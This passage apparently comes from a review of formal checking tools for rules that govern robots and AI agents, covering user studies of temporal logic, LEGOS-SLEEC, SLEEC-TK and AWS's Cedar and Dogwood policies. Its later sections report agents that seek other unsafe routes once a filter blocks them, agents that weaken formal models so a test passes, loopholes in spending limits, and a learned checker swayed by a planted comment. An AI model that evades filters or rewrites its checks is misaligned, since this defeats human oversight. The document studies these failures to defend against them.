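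In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next one. At one point the program proposes a formula that requires only that every pickup lead to a later delivery. The user rejects the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which this formula allows, so the program replaces it with the correct formula. The program also prompts the user to say whether something required is missing. If the user replies that a delivery should follow a pickup, the program needs 16 verdicts on traces in total, compared with 20 without that reply.

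Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared its guess with every rival formula, it always found the target, after an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten traces. Another program acted as the user in these tests. A person makes mistakes, and a single wrong verdict permanently rules out the correct formula. If someone judges 95 per cent of traces correctly and their errors are independent, they have a 44 per cent chance of judging all of 16 traces correctly.

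### Every request on which two policies differ

When someone edits a policy that applies to each request separately, a tool can sometimes show the whole effect of the edit, not just one example. This is called change-impact analysis. Margrave, a tool that Fisler and colleagues presented in 2005, lists every request on which two access policies differ.

A small case can use the three conditions from the earlier curtain table: whether the user is dressed (*d*), whether it is night (*n*) and whether a support call is waiting (*s*). Suppose the robot may open the curtain only for a dressed user in the daytime. An editor wants to help people who call for support at night and adds "or a support call is waiting". The old policy is *d* ∧ ¬*n*, and the new one is (*d* ∧ ¬*n*) ∨ *s*. They differ exactly when:

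*s* ∧ ¬(*d* ∧ ¬*n*)

Three of the eight combinations satisfy this, and the new policy permits an opening in all of them:

- A dressed user has called for support at night.
- An under-dressed user has called for support in the daytime.
- An under-dressed user has called for support at night.

The editor was thinking only of the first case. The other two expose the user, although nobody had written a privacy rule that a solver could check. The list also confirms that the edit removes no permissions.

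The same comparison works for the permission rules of AI agents, as long as each rule evaluates requests separately. For rules about whole traces, two versions may differ on infinitely many traces, so a tool has to describe the difference with a formula or show a few examples. A comparison also won't reveal a harm that both versions permit. If the old policy already allowed the robot to open the curtain while a visitor was sleeping by the window, that case won't appear among the differences.

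### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

In all these methods, a person makes the final judgment. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can judge a specification without any tool. They used signal temporal logic (STL), in which rules can combine time limits with measured values such as distances.

The 62 participants saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants judged whether every plan the specification permitted would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some permitted plan would lose. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English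 or decision trees.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give about 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 per cent.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That isn't enough to show that a specification is valid, because a single losing plan makes it invalid. For safety rules, mistaking an invalid specification for a valid one is the worse error, because it lets faulty specifications through.

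Participants preferred the English version but scored no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. The 13 people who reported knowing formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

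Most participants were new to such logic, and all were new to this task, so the figure is weak evidence of how a trained safety engineer would perform. It still casts serious doubt on the common claim that people can easily interpret formal rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than its authors.

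### Asking people to show their work

If people stop too early, making them construct traces might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, with 55 adults and a similar game. Each person judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The specifications were longer than in the first experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols.

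A control group answered without drawing routes. The other participants first had to draw routes on the map, either three that obeyed the specification and won, to answer "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost, to answer "invalid". In one of the groups that drew routes, a runtime monitor rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
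|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback from the monitor | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, without a detectable gain in accuracy. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification they were meant to follow, which suggests that many people had misunderstood the rules before they reached a verdict.

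Understanding the rules was not enough either. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn routes more often than right answers did. The task may have encouraged this by accepting three winning routes as support for "valid", although no number of winning routes can rule out a losing one. One participant found the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way to let that happen.

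The experiment was too small to show that drawing routes is useless, because only about 15 people remained in each group after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up. Given the reported spread, the five-point gap between the control group and the group with feedback is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The bias towards "valid" also wasn't significant this time.

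### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Other experiments tested individual formulas, where it is easier to see what goes wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of research, over two years, on how people understand LTL. The participants were 90 students, another 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The research began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, didn't notice.

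The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether particular traces satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas from English. Students and researchers made similar mistakes. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, many people misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and some ignored an "always" or "eventually" in a formula or added one that wasn't there.

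In one survey question, respondents had to judge whether the formula "Red" holds for a panel with red, green and blue lights if the red light is off at first and on from the second step. It doesn't, because a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step. A reader who mentally adds "eventually" will give the wrong answer.

People can misread "until" because its everyday meaning is loose. The LTL formula "*light* U *nurse*" requires that a nurse eventually arrive. It also allows the light to stay on afterwards, although many people would expect it to go off.

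Finite traces create further ways to misread a formula, which Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) later studied in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*. In the finite-trace version that Roy and Huang use, X *p* ("next *p*") is false at the last step because no step follows it. G(X *p*) is therefore false on every non-empty trace, although it seems to require only that *p* hold at every step after the first.

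These errors are a good argument for showing people traces. An author who misunderstands "until" while writing a rule will probably misread it in the same way during a review. A trace in which the light stays on after the nurse has arrived doesn't depend on the notation, so the author can spot the problem. Distinguishing traces can also expose ambiguous English. One of Greenman and colleagues' sentences says that if *x*₁ is ever true, *x*₂ must always be true. This could mean:

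- F *x*₁ → G *x*₂, where *x*₂ must be true from the very start.
- G(*x*₁ → G *x*₂), where *x*₂ must be true from the moment *x*₁ is.

A trace in which both signals are false at first and true from the third step onwards violates the first formula but satisfies the second. The author only has to decide whether that trace is acceptable.

People also make mistakes when judging traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey's questions about traces and formulas. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, perhaps because the survey's participants had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. The participants still found it harder to recognise traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it.

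### Which examples help

A solver usually returns whichever example it finds first. Researchers have proposed choosing the example by a rule instead, such as returning the smallest counterexample. Danas, Nelson and colleagues, in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, tested some of these rules on more than 60 students in a course that taught Alloy.

In one exercise, students had to repair a description of a scheme for freeing computer memory. The scheme fails when blocks of memory refer to each other in a cycle, so the right repair was to ban all such cycles. One group saw only the smallest counterexamples, in which a block refers to itself. Of its 35 students, 28 switched back to Alloy's ordinary output. Of the seven who stayed, three banned all cycles and three banned only blocks that refer to themselves. A second group saw large counterexamples and did no better. Of its 25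 students, 15 stayed with them, and two found the right repair. So many students switched back that the two groups can't be compared fairly, but the partial repairs suggest how a small example can mislead.

An author can make the same mistake with the curtain rules. In the single-event trace, the robot opens the curtain on an under-dressed user who never asked. An author who sees only this trace might ban openings without a request, but the robot could still expose an under-dressed user who asks. A second trace that includes a request would prevent this mistake. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* also reports crowd-sourced studies in which minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

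A single example also shows what the rules permit but not what they require. *The Power of "Why" and "Why Not"* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) describes an extension of Alloy meant to address this. Users can ask why something is or isn't true in an example, and the tool highlights the rules responsible. Danas and colleagues compared these explanations with unsatisfiable cores. Among students who had to choose a repair, 79 per cent of those with a core chose correctly, compared with 66 per cent of those with explanations. Online workers who had to say which rule forbade a situation did much better with explanations than with cores, by 54 to 18 per cent on one puzzle and 73 to 43 per cent on another. Even so, the explanation on the first puzzle highlighted only one rule, and 46 per cent of the workers who saw it chose a different one.

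Dyer and colleagues recruited 848 people online for a larger experiment on forbidden examples. Participants were not told the rules and tried to work out what was allowed from examples of an imaginary situation, such as a dinner at which exactly two creatures must cook. The seven groups differed in whether they saw examples one at a time or several together, and in whether they also saw forbidden examples, labelled as such. Participants then sorted eight new examples into allowed and forbidden, and picked the four real rules from a list of eight.

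The display affected how well people sorted the examples in the two simpler situations, but not in a more complicated one about space travel. People who had seen forbidden examples generally did better, while showing several permitted examples at once had no clear effect. Near misses therefore seem to help people recognise bad behaviour in simple cases, but no display significantly affected how well people picked out the real rules.

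The order of the examples matters too, because people don't look at many. Dyer and colleagues logged about 41,000 searches by students in a course. When students looked beyond the first example, they viewed a median of five. Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, cites a study in which users preferred to see a broad set of examples, although researchers had long thought that model finders overwhelmed people with them. She suspects that the real problem is the distance between an example and the constraints that produced it, and proposes an editor that updates the examples as the user types.

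### Whether tool support would change the results

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that these experiments made people do by hand what engineers leave to programs. This is a fair criticism of the capture-the-flag studies. "Blue wins" is a precise condition, so a model checker could have searched for a losing plan in every case. The participants were bad at searching through many possible plans, which such tools do well.

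The reply is weaker when no formula for the goal exists, because a program can't identify a bad trace without one and can only show people traces to judge. That may be easier for them than reading a formula, but none of these experiments measured how accurately people judge traces against what they themselves want. Greenman and colleagues asked people to compare traces with formulas, Dyer and colleagues had them compare examples with hidden rules, and Roy and Huang used a simulated user.

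Some people who use such tools report that they help find errors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations with STL Debugger, which generates examples from a formula. The researchers had a background in logic but still found the tool useful for discovering where their formulas differed from what they meant. The team that formalised the Lockheed Martin requirements caught an error in a similar way with FRET's simulator. But neither team had a comparison group, so these reports can't show how many errors the tools missed.

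Most recent experiments have not tested how well people judge whether a specification is right. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications from 1 to 5. Their ratings show whether a specification seems accurate to readers, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students worked on verification tasks with and without a tool based on a language model. They succeeded more often and worked faster with the tool, but their task was to write specifications that would pass supplied tests, so they didn't have to judge whether a finished specification was right.

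The closest existing comparison between tool users and unaided readers is Hurley and colleagues' comparison of a group that had a monitor with a control group. That monitor only checked routes that people had thought of themselves. The missing experiment would give one group sets of rules and the other group the same rules with traces from a solver, including near misses and distinguishing traces. Some rule sets would contain planted errors and others would be correct, so that participants could not score well by approving or rejecting everything. If scores varied as much as in Hurley and colleagues' study, about 36 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

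Such an experiment should also test how to word the question. Someone who tends to approve whatever a tool shows them would accept the trace with the 25-minute wait and end up with the 30-minute limit, whichever limit they wanted. Whenever one version of a rule is stricter than the other, approving the trace rules out the stricter one. To avoid this bias, Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a particular one is valid. They also suggest showing example behaviours next to the specification.

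Planted errors also have a limitation, because the experimenters must decide what the correct rules are. Having nurses judge rules for their own ward would be closer to real use, but the experimenters would have no answer key. They could still show each nurse the same trace twice, some days apart. A nurse who gives different verdicts has either made an error on one of the days or changed her mind, and a tool that discards rules after a single answer would go wrong in both cases.

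## What the checks found in rules written for AI systems

Feng and colleagues ran their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on 233 rules for nine systems and had the people who wrote the rules judge which of its reports described real problems. "SLEEC" stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express.

The writers were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Two to five of them wrote the rules for each system, then met to review the rules by hand and agree on them. After they had agreed, the tool's developers ran the checks, in one session per system with the people who had written its rules. The table shows the problems that the writers accepted as real.

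| System | Stage | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictions | Harms left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, a home-help robot | Deployed | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASPEN, drones that detect tree disease | Design | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoCar, a car that gives priority to emergency vehicles | Design | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| BSN, a patient monitor | Prototype | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
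| DressAssist, a dressing robot | Prototype | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot, a factory robot | Prototype | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| DAISY, a triage system for emergency patients | Prototype | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| DPA, a checker of data contracts against privacy law | Design | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD, a system that manages drivers' attention | Prototype | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

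The tool found no vacuous conflicts, in which a rule's trigger makes a breach certain, and neither did an older tool that checks for the same fault. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the manual review. The review was less good at catching situational conflicts, which appear only after certain events. The tool found 20 of these, and each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measurements that the system could take. A reader who goes through the rules one by one is unlikely to notice such a combination.

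Twelve of the 20 conflicts were in the two sets of rules for cars, which contain a fifth of all the rules. The number of exceptions doesn't explain this, because SafeSCAD's rules have 3 exceptions and 16 problems, while DressAssist's have 39 exceptions and 2 problems.

Every rule set failed to rule out at least one harm. The writers rejected six further reports of such harms because the harm had been described too generally. Some of the other reports of harms took long discussion, including one about whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. The writers rejected none of the reports about conflicts, redundancies or over-restriction.

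Harms the rules left open make up more than half of the problems, but this share partly depends on how many harms each team listed. A team that lists twice as many will probably get more reports about the same rules. Feng and colleagues also counted only the harms that the rules failed to prevent, so their count of 38 can't be converted into a failure rate.

Systems at an earlier stage of development had more problems per rule. The three at the design stage had roughly one problem for every two rules, the five prototypes one for every four, and the deployed robot one for every ten. Review and testing may have removed problems over time, but one deployed system is not enough to show this.

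The exact number of problems is uncertain. The table adds up to 68, but the paper's table of repairs adds up to 63, with 11 problems instead of 15 for AutoCar and 1 instead of 2 for DressAssist. The abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for the same number of rules. Neither paper explains the differences. Even if all five problems missing from the table of repairs were harms left open, harms left open would still be the largest group, at 33 of 63.

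### Repairs, and the limits of the evaluation

The writers repaired the rules in the same sessions. According to the table of repairs, they made 87 changes: 52 new rules, 20 refinements, 9 deletions and 6 merges. They also added 15 definitions of events or measurements, and classed one SafeSCAD problem as too complex. The AutoCar team added 20 rules to its original 19.

Adding a rule to close a gap can create a new conflict, as the ban on opening the curtain for an under-dressed user did. The evaluation includes no counts from a second run after the repairs, so it doesn't show whether the repaired rule sets were free of faults. A second run would have taken little time, since the first took 21 to 49 seconds per rule set on an ordinary laptop according to the text, or 20 to 46 according to the table.

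All the writers also co-authored the paper, so they had a stake in the project even though Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people who developed the tool. The study had no control group. The writers said they would rather have skipped the manual review and used the tool directly, which they thought would have saved at least ten hours. Nobody tested whether the tool would have caught everything the review caught. A solver can't check some of the problems people notice in a meeting, such as an unkind rule, because no formula expresses them.

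The tool's developers were in the room, so the sessions don't show how well the writers would have managed alone. Kolyakov and colleagues report that when the first version rejected a rule because of a typing error or an event people had forgotten to define, they often had to guess the reason. The newer version has an editor that catches such mistakes. It also lists the existing rules that mention the same events as each harm left open. The list helped when it had three rules but was less helpful when it had nine, because people then had to read most of the rule set.

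### Checking rules in pairs, and checking a design

SLEECVAL, an earlier tool for the same rule language, translates the rules into tock-CSP, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). Tock-CSP is a notation for processes that interact over time, in which an event called a "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. With one tock per minute, a trace that obeys the request rule for the curtain could be a request, three tocks and an opening. The model checker FDR then compares the processes. It can check, for example, whether one rule allows every behaviour that another allows.

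A newer toolkit, SLEEC-TK, automates this method. According to Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, SLEEC-TK checks pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancies, while LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set and also looks for over-restriction and for harms the rules still allow.

Comparing rules in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined, such as the one between the signal, follow-through and waiting rules. It also misses some redundancies. For example, it would not report the request rule as redundant, because only the signal and follow-through rules together imply it. Feng and colleagues didn't compare how many faults the two kinds of tool find, because the tools define faults differently.

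Unlike LEGOS-SLEEC, SLEEC-TK can check a robot's design against the rules. The engineer draws the design as a diagram in the RoboChart language, and the tool translates it into the same notation as the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, a home-help robot has to call for emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but its engineers have mistakenly made it give priority to the task it is already doing.

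The checker returns a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the ingredients after three tocks and calls two tocks later, five minutes after the fall and one minute late. The rule is correct, so checking the rules alone could not have found the fault.

### A procedure for AI agents, tried on one robot

These tools cover two of the five stages in the procedure that Calinescu and colleagues propose for AI agents. Developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others then derive rules from general principles. The third stage checks the rules for faults, the fourth builds them into the agent's training and its runtime controls, and the fifth verifies the agent against them. If a team can't complete a stage, even after going back to an earlier one, it should cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues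 consider cancellation a good outcome because it prevents the use of an agent that could violate people's norms.

They illustrate the procedure with ALMI, which they describe as a prototype although Feng and colleagues list it as deployed. Two of its rules are a timed version of the earlier example about a fire and a fall:

- **Fire rule:** When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls for emergency support within 2 minutes.
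- **Fall rule:** When the robot detects a person on the floor, it calls for emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it does not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses a call, and the alarm sounds at minute *a*. The fire rule requires a call by minute *a* + 2, but the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. The robot cannot follow both rules if *a* + 2 ≤ 4, which means the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall.

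Calinescu and colleagues also find that the fall rule is too restrictive. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the rule stops the robot from calling in time for the person who most needs help. They limit the ban to 1 minute and apply it only if the person is responsive. The robot now also has to find out whether the person responds, for example by asking if they are okay.

The shorter ban solves the conflict if the alarm follows a single fall, because at least a minute then remains for the call. But the conflict can still occur if the person falls and refuses a call 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, before the robot has called. The ban then lasts until 2 minutes 30 seconds after the alarm, which is past the fire rule's deadline. A robot could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds.

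That solution fails if the robot's detector reports a person on the floor once a minute. Each report starts a new one-minute ban, so a robot whose user keeps refusing could never call about the fire. The revised rules are therefore unrealizable unless something limits how often the detector reports.

Calinescu and colleagues' account of the implementation suggests a better repair. They describe a runtime guardrail that stops the robot from calling without the person's agreement unless something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. The written fall rule lacks this exception, so if the guardrail works as described, the robot will behave sensibly but follow a different rule from the one in the specification. Adding the exception to the written rule and keeping the one-minute ban would remove both dead ends, and a solver could then check the rule the robot actually follows.

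*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a separate project that used LEGOS-SLEEC and found a conflict over consent in the rules for a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. The patient can change what they consent to. If a new consent setting takes effect during outdoor monitoring, one rule requires the monitoring to continue and another forbids it. Each rule makes sense when the setting changes between sessions, but nobody had decided what should happen when it changes during one.

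### Permission rules for software agents

AgentCore Policy is the permission check for software agents from the first section. AWS released a preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and the full version in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Its rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, which makes it possible to turn each policy into a formula. A tool called Cedar Analysis then answers questions about every possible request at once. If allow(*x*) means that the policy allows request *x*, the main questions are:

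- **Does the policy ever allow anything?** The solver looks for a request with allow(*x*). AWS gives the example of a refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be "Gold" and "Platinum" at the same time. The author meant "or", and the solver finds no request that passes.
- **Does it allow everything?** The solver looks for a request with ¬allow(*x*). If there is none, the conditions have no effect, as in the bulk-discount policy from the first section.
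- **Does one rule cancel another?** In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permission never takes effect.
- **What has changed since the last version?** This is the change-impact analysis described earlier, applied to tool calls.

The last question helps with edits that are easy to misread. Suppose a policy allows discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. Orders of 50 to 200 items that include a limited-edition product now get the discount, so the policy allows more, although the added condition makes it look stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the discount rules have become "more permissive" and that the refund rules are equivalent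 to the old ones, but it can't determine whether the editor intended the change.

Rules in Cedar can't leave an agent with no way to comply, as the fire and fall rules can, because they only permit or forbid actions and never require them. Every request gets a definite answer, because Cedar denies by default and "forbid" rules take priority. A contradiction between two rules therefore appears as a permission that never takes effect. But Cedar can't express a duty, such as calling for help within two minutes.

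AgentCore runs these checks when somebody writes a policy and again when an operator attaches it to the gateway. If the second check finds a logical error, the attachment fails and the operator gets a description of the problem. The documentation also lists a setting that ignores all findings, so a policy in use may not have passed the checks. AWS has also used a theorem prover to prove properties of Cedar itself, and it tests the working program against the proven version. This is evidence that the service applies policies as written, including any errors in them.

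The automatic checks are weakest on the fault that was most common in Feng and colleagues' evaluation. Suppose an operator wants to limit refunds to $500 but types $5,000 by mistake. The policy allows some requests and denies others, so it passes the first two checks. It doesn't conflict with any other rule, and if it is new, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The solver can't detect the mistake because its input doesn't include the intended $500 limit.

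The operator could still use the comparison to test for this harm by writing a second policy that permits exactly the refunds below $500 and checking whether the real policy is more permissive. This amounts to the insufficiency check for single requests.

### Rules about sequences of tool calls

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, the language from the first section whose rules can refer to earlier events. These rules can also count the agent's calls to a tool or add up the amounts it has sent. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood and that AgentCore Policy already supports the new language. However, Cedar's analysis tools can't handle conditions about earlier events, so a set of policies that includes such conditions can no longer be analysed formally. AWS gives this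 as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

Rules about sequences of actions are easier to get wrong than rules about single actions. InfoQ describes a rule meant to limit an agent's transfers to a total of $5,000. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, an agent can send three requests for $2,000 at once. None has been completed when the rule checks them, so the total is zero each time and all three go through. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes it block the third.

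Some rules have to count completed actions rather than requests. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that forbids a transfer if another was completed within the last minute. If the rule counted requests instead, each request would block itself, because the record already includes the request under review, and the agent could never transfer anything. In a plain Cedar policy, the analyser would catch a permission that never works, but in Dogwood the author has to notice it.

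But the rule about completed transfers has the same weakness as the spending limit. Two requests sent together both pass, because neither has been completed. AWS's example of an approval that is good for only one transfer has this weakness too, since an agent can use the same approval twice if it sends a second request before the first is complete. For the one-minute rule, the author can avoid both faults by counting requests and forbidding a transfer when the count for the last minute exceeds one, so that the first request passes and the second is blocked.

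The spending limit in AWS's documentation also depends on the unstated assumption that transfer amounts are never negative. The rule adds up the "amount" field of each transfer, which can be any whole number, including a negative one. If the transfer tool accepted a negative amount, the agent could lower its running total and then send more money. A solver checking for breaches of the limit would find this quickly. The tool may well reject negative amounts, but then the limit depends on the tool as well as on the policy.

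AWS does warn about another gap in its limits, which apply only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller who has reached the limit can start a new session with a count of zero. AWS therefore advises against relying on such a rule to stop a determined caller.

AWS has since announced a local engine for Dogwood and a sandbox for agents that uses it. InfoQ's report lists further plans, including rules about what must eventually happen, which would add duties to the language. Duties could leave an agent with no way to follow every rule, so a policy set would need conflict checks that plain Cedar does not.

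### Which faults each tool can find

The tools differ enough that a clean result from one says little about the faults that another looks for.

| Fault | LEGOS-SLEEC | SLEEC-TK | Cedar Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules conflict | Whole set, though it misses some situational conflicts | Pairs of rules | Reports permissions that another rule cancels |
| A rule is redundant | Whole set | Pairs of rules | Whole set |
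| The rules allow a listed harm | Yes | No | Only by comparison with a second policy |
| The rules forbid a necessary behaviour | Yes | No | Reports policies that never allow anything |
| An edit has changed what the rules allow | No direct check | No direct check | Yes |
| The system's design breaks a rule | No | Yes | No |

Only the LEGOS-SLEEC evaluation gives counts for several kinds of fault in rules for AI systems. AWS explains its checks with invented examples and doesn't report how often customers' policies fail them. The LEGOS-SLEEC counts agree with evidence from other software. Most of the errors that Goldweber and colleagues found in the specifications of verified programs also allowed results the specification should have excluded. Conflicts that depend on timing were common too, in Feng and colleagues' rules for cars and in the car projects at Bosch, where half of the reviewed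 sets had at least one.

### Whether the systems behaved more safely

None of these studies measured whether repairing the rules made a system safer. Feng and colleagues' evaluation ended with the repaired rules, and Calinescu and colleagues' example ended with a check of the robot's design. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the same system under the old and new rules and count the harms under each.

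The closest evidence is about enforcement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents based on language models. In one study of household agents, monitoring the agent as it worked reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. This suggests that rules can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the quality of the rules matters.

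Another study in the review tested a filter on τ-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use tools to carry out transactions. The filter blocked 94 per cent of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked an unsafe action, the agents looked for other ways to reach the same goal, and some of those were also unsafe.

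A filter that blocks most unsafe actions can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions in a task and the filter independently blocks each with a probability of 94 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. This figure is rough because real attempts are not independent. An agent that learns what the filter blocks can choose its next attempt accordingly. A list of harms is therefore more useful if it describes results, such as a customer receiving more than $500, rather than individual tool calls that could cause them.

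Dantas and colleagues warn that the τ-Bench result comes from a single study and needs replication. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

A small part of the missing comparison would be easy to run with existing tools. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore can record what a policy would have decided without enforcing it. An operator could enforce the old rules, run the repaired ones in this mode on the same requests, and have people judge each case where the decisions differ. This would show whether the repair improved individual decisions, but not what the agent would have tried after a refusal, which is where the agents in the τ-Bench study went wrong.

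## Whether the checking tools should exclude machine learning

Solvers can't read most of the documents that developers write for AI systems, and people who check rules by eye often misjudge them. It is therefore tempting to give the job to a language model. The argument against doing so has four premises, some with much better support than others:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| An error in the specification passes into every test and proof that relies on it. | This follows from what a proof is. |
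| A learned checker may make the same mistakes as the system that the specification constrains. | Mostly conjecture. Learned checkers do make mistakes, but that is a weaker claim. |
| The constrained system, or text that it wrote, may influence a learned checker. | Conjecture, with some indirect evidence. |
| Other people can check a solver's answer without trusting the solver. | True if the solver supplies a trace or a proof. |

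AWS uses a short version of this argument, that one probabilistic system can't give a formal guarantee about another. AWS sells a solver-based alternative, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The claim is still correct, because a language model's verdict is not a proof, but it doesn't settle whether learned models should have any part in checking.

### Shared mistakes and outside influence

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 learned checkers that judged whether a robot had completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a checker recognises. Dantas and colleagues describe a more favourable study, in which language models checking robot plans caught up to 90 per cent of the errors, but Dantas and colleagues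 rate the study at high risk of bias.

Neither result shows whether a checker goes wrong on the same cases as the system it is meant to constrain. Suppose each goes wrong on 20 per cent of difficult cases. Both go wrong together on 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but on 20 per cent if they go wrong on the same cases. The checker's accuracy is the same either way, so measuring it doesn't show how often the errors overlap. Shared errors are plausible because language models learn from much of the same text and may misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

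A language model checking a set of rules might be influenced by a comment such as "the ethics board has confirmed that these rules don't conflict", whereas a solver ignores comments. But a team normally checks a specification before running the AI system it constrains, so the system has little opportunity to influence the check unless it helped write the rules.

Using a solver isn't enough if an AI agent wrote or edited the formal model being checked. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents told to make a model pass a test may weaken its rules or fit it to the expected results. The pass is then worthless even if the program running the test is exact, because the agent has changed what the program tests.

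### Errors in solvers

Solvers are large programs and have bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes tests of two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. The testing tool takes a formula and replaces an operator with another that accepts the same kinds of value, such as "greater than" with "equals". It then gives the new formula to both solvers. If one returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", at least one of them has a bug.

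In one year, the solvers' developers confirmed 819 bugs the team had found. Of these, 184 were soundness bugs, the most serious kind, which make a solver return the wrong answer. Z3 had 157 of them. Before such testing campaigns began, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 in more than three years. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues found 29 critical bugs in seven solvers with a similar method (*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, 2020).

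These counts show that a solver's answer alone is not a proof either, but they don't measure how often a solver gives a wrong answer about an ordinary set of rules. The teams generated huge numbers of formulas to provoke errors, and the developers had already fixed 685 of the 819 bugs when Winterer and colleagues published.

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the check. The reassuring answer is "satisfiable" in some checks and "unsatisfiable" in others, but only a "satisfiable" answer comes with an example.

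| Check | Reassuring answer | What others can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule be triggered without a breach? | Satisfiable | The trace |
| Do the rules allow a necessary behaviour? | Satisfiable | The trace |
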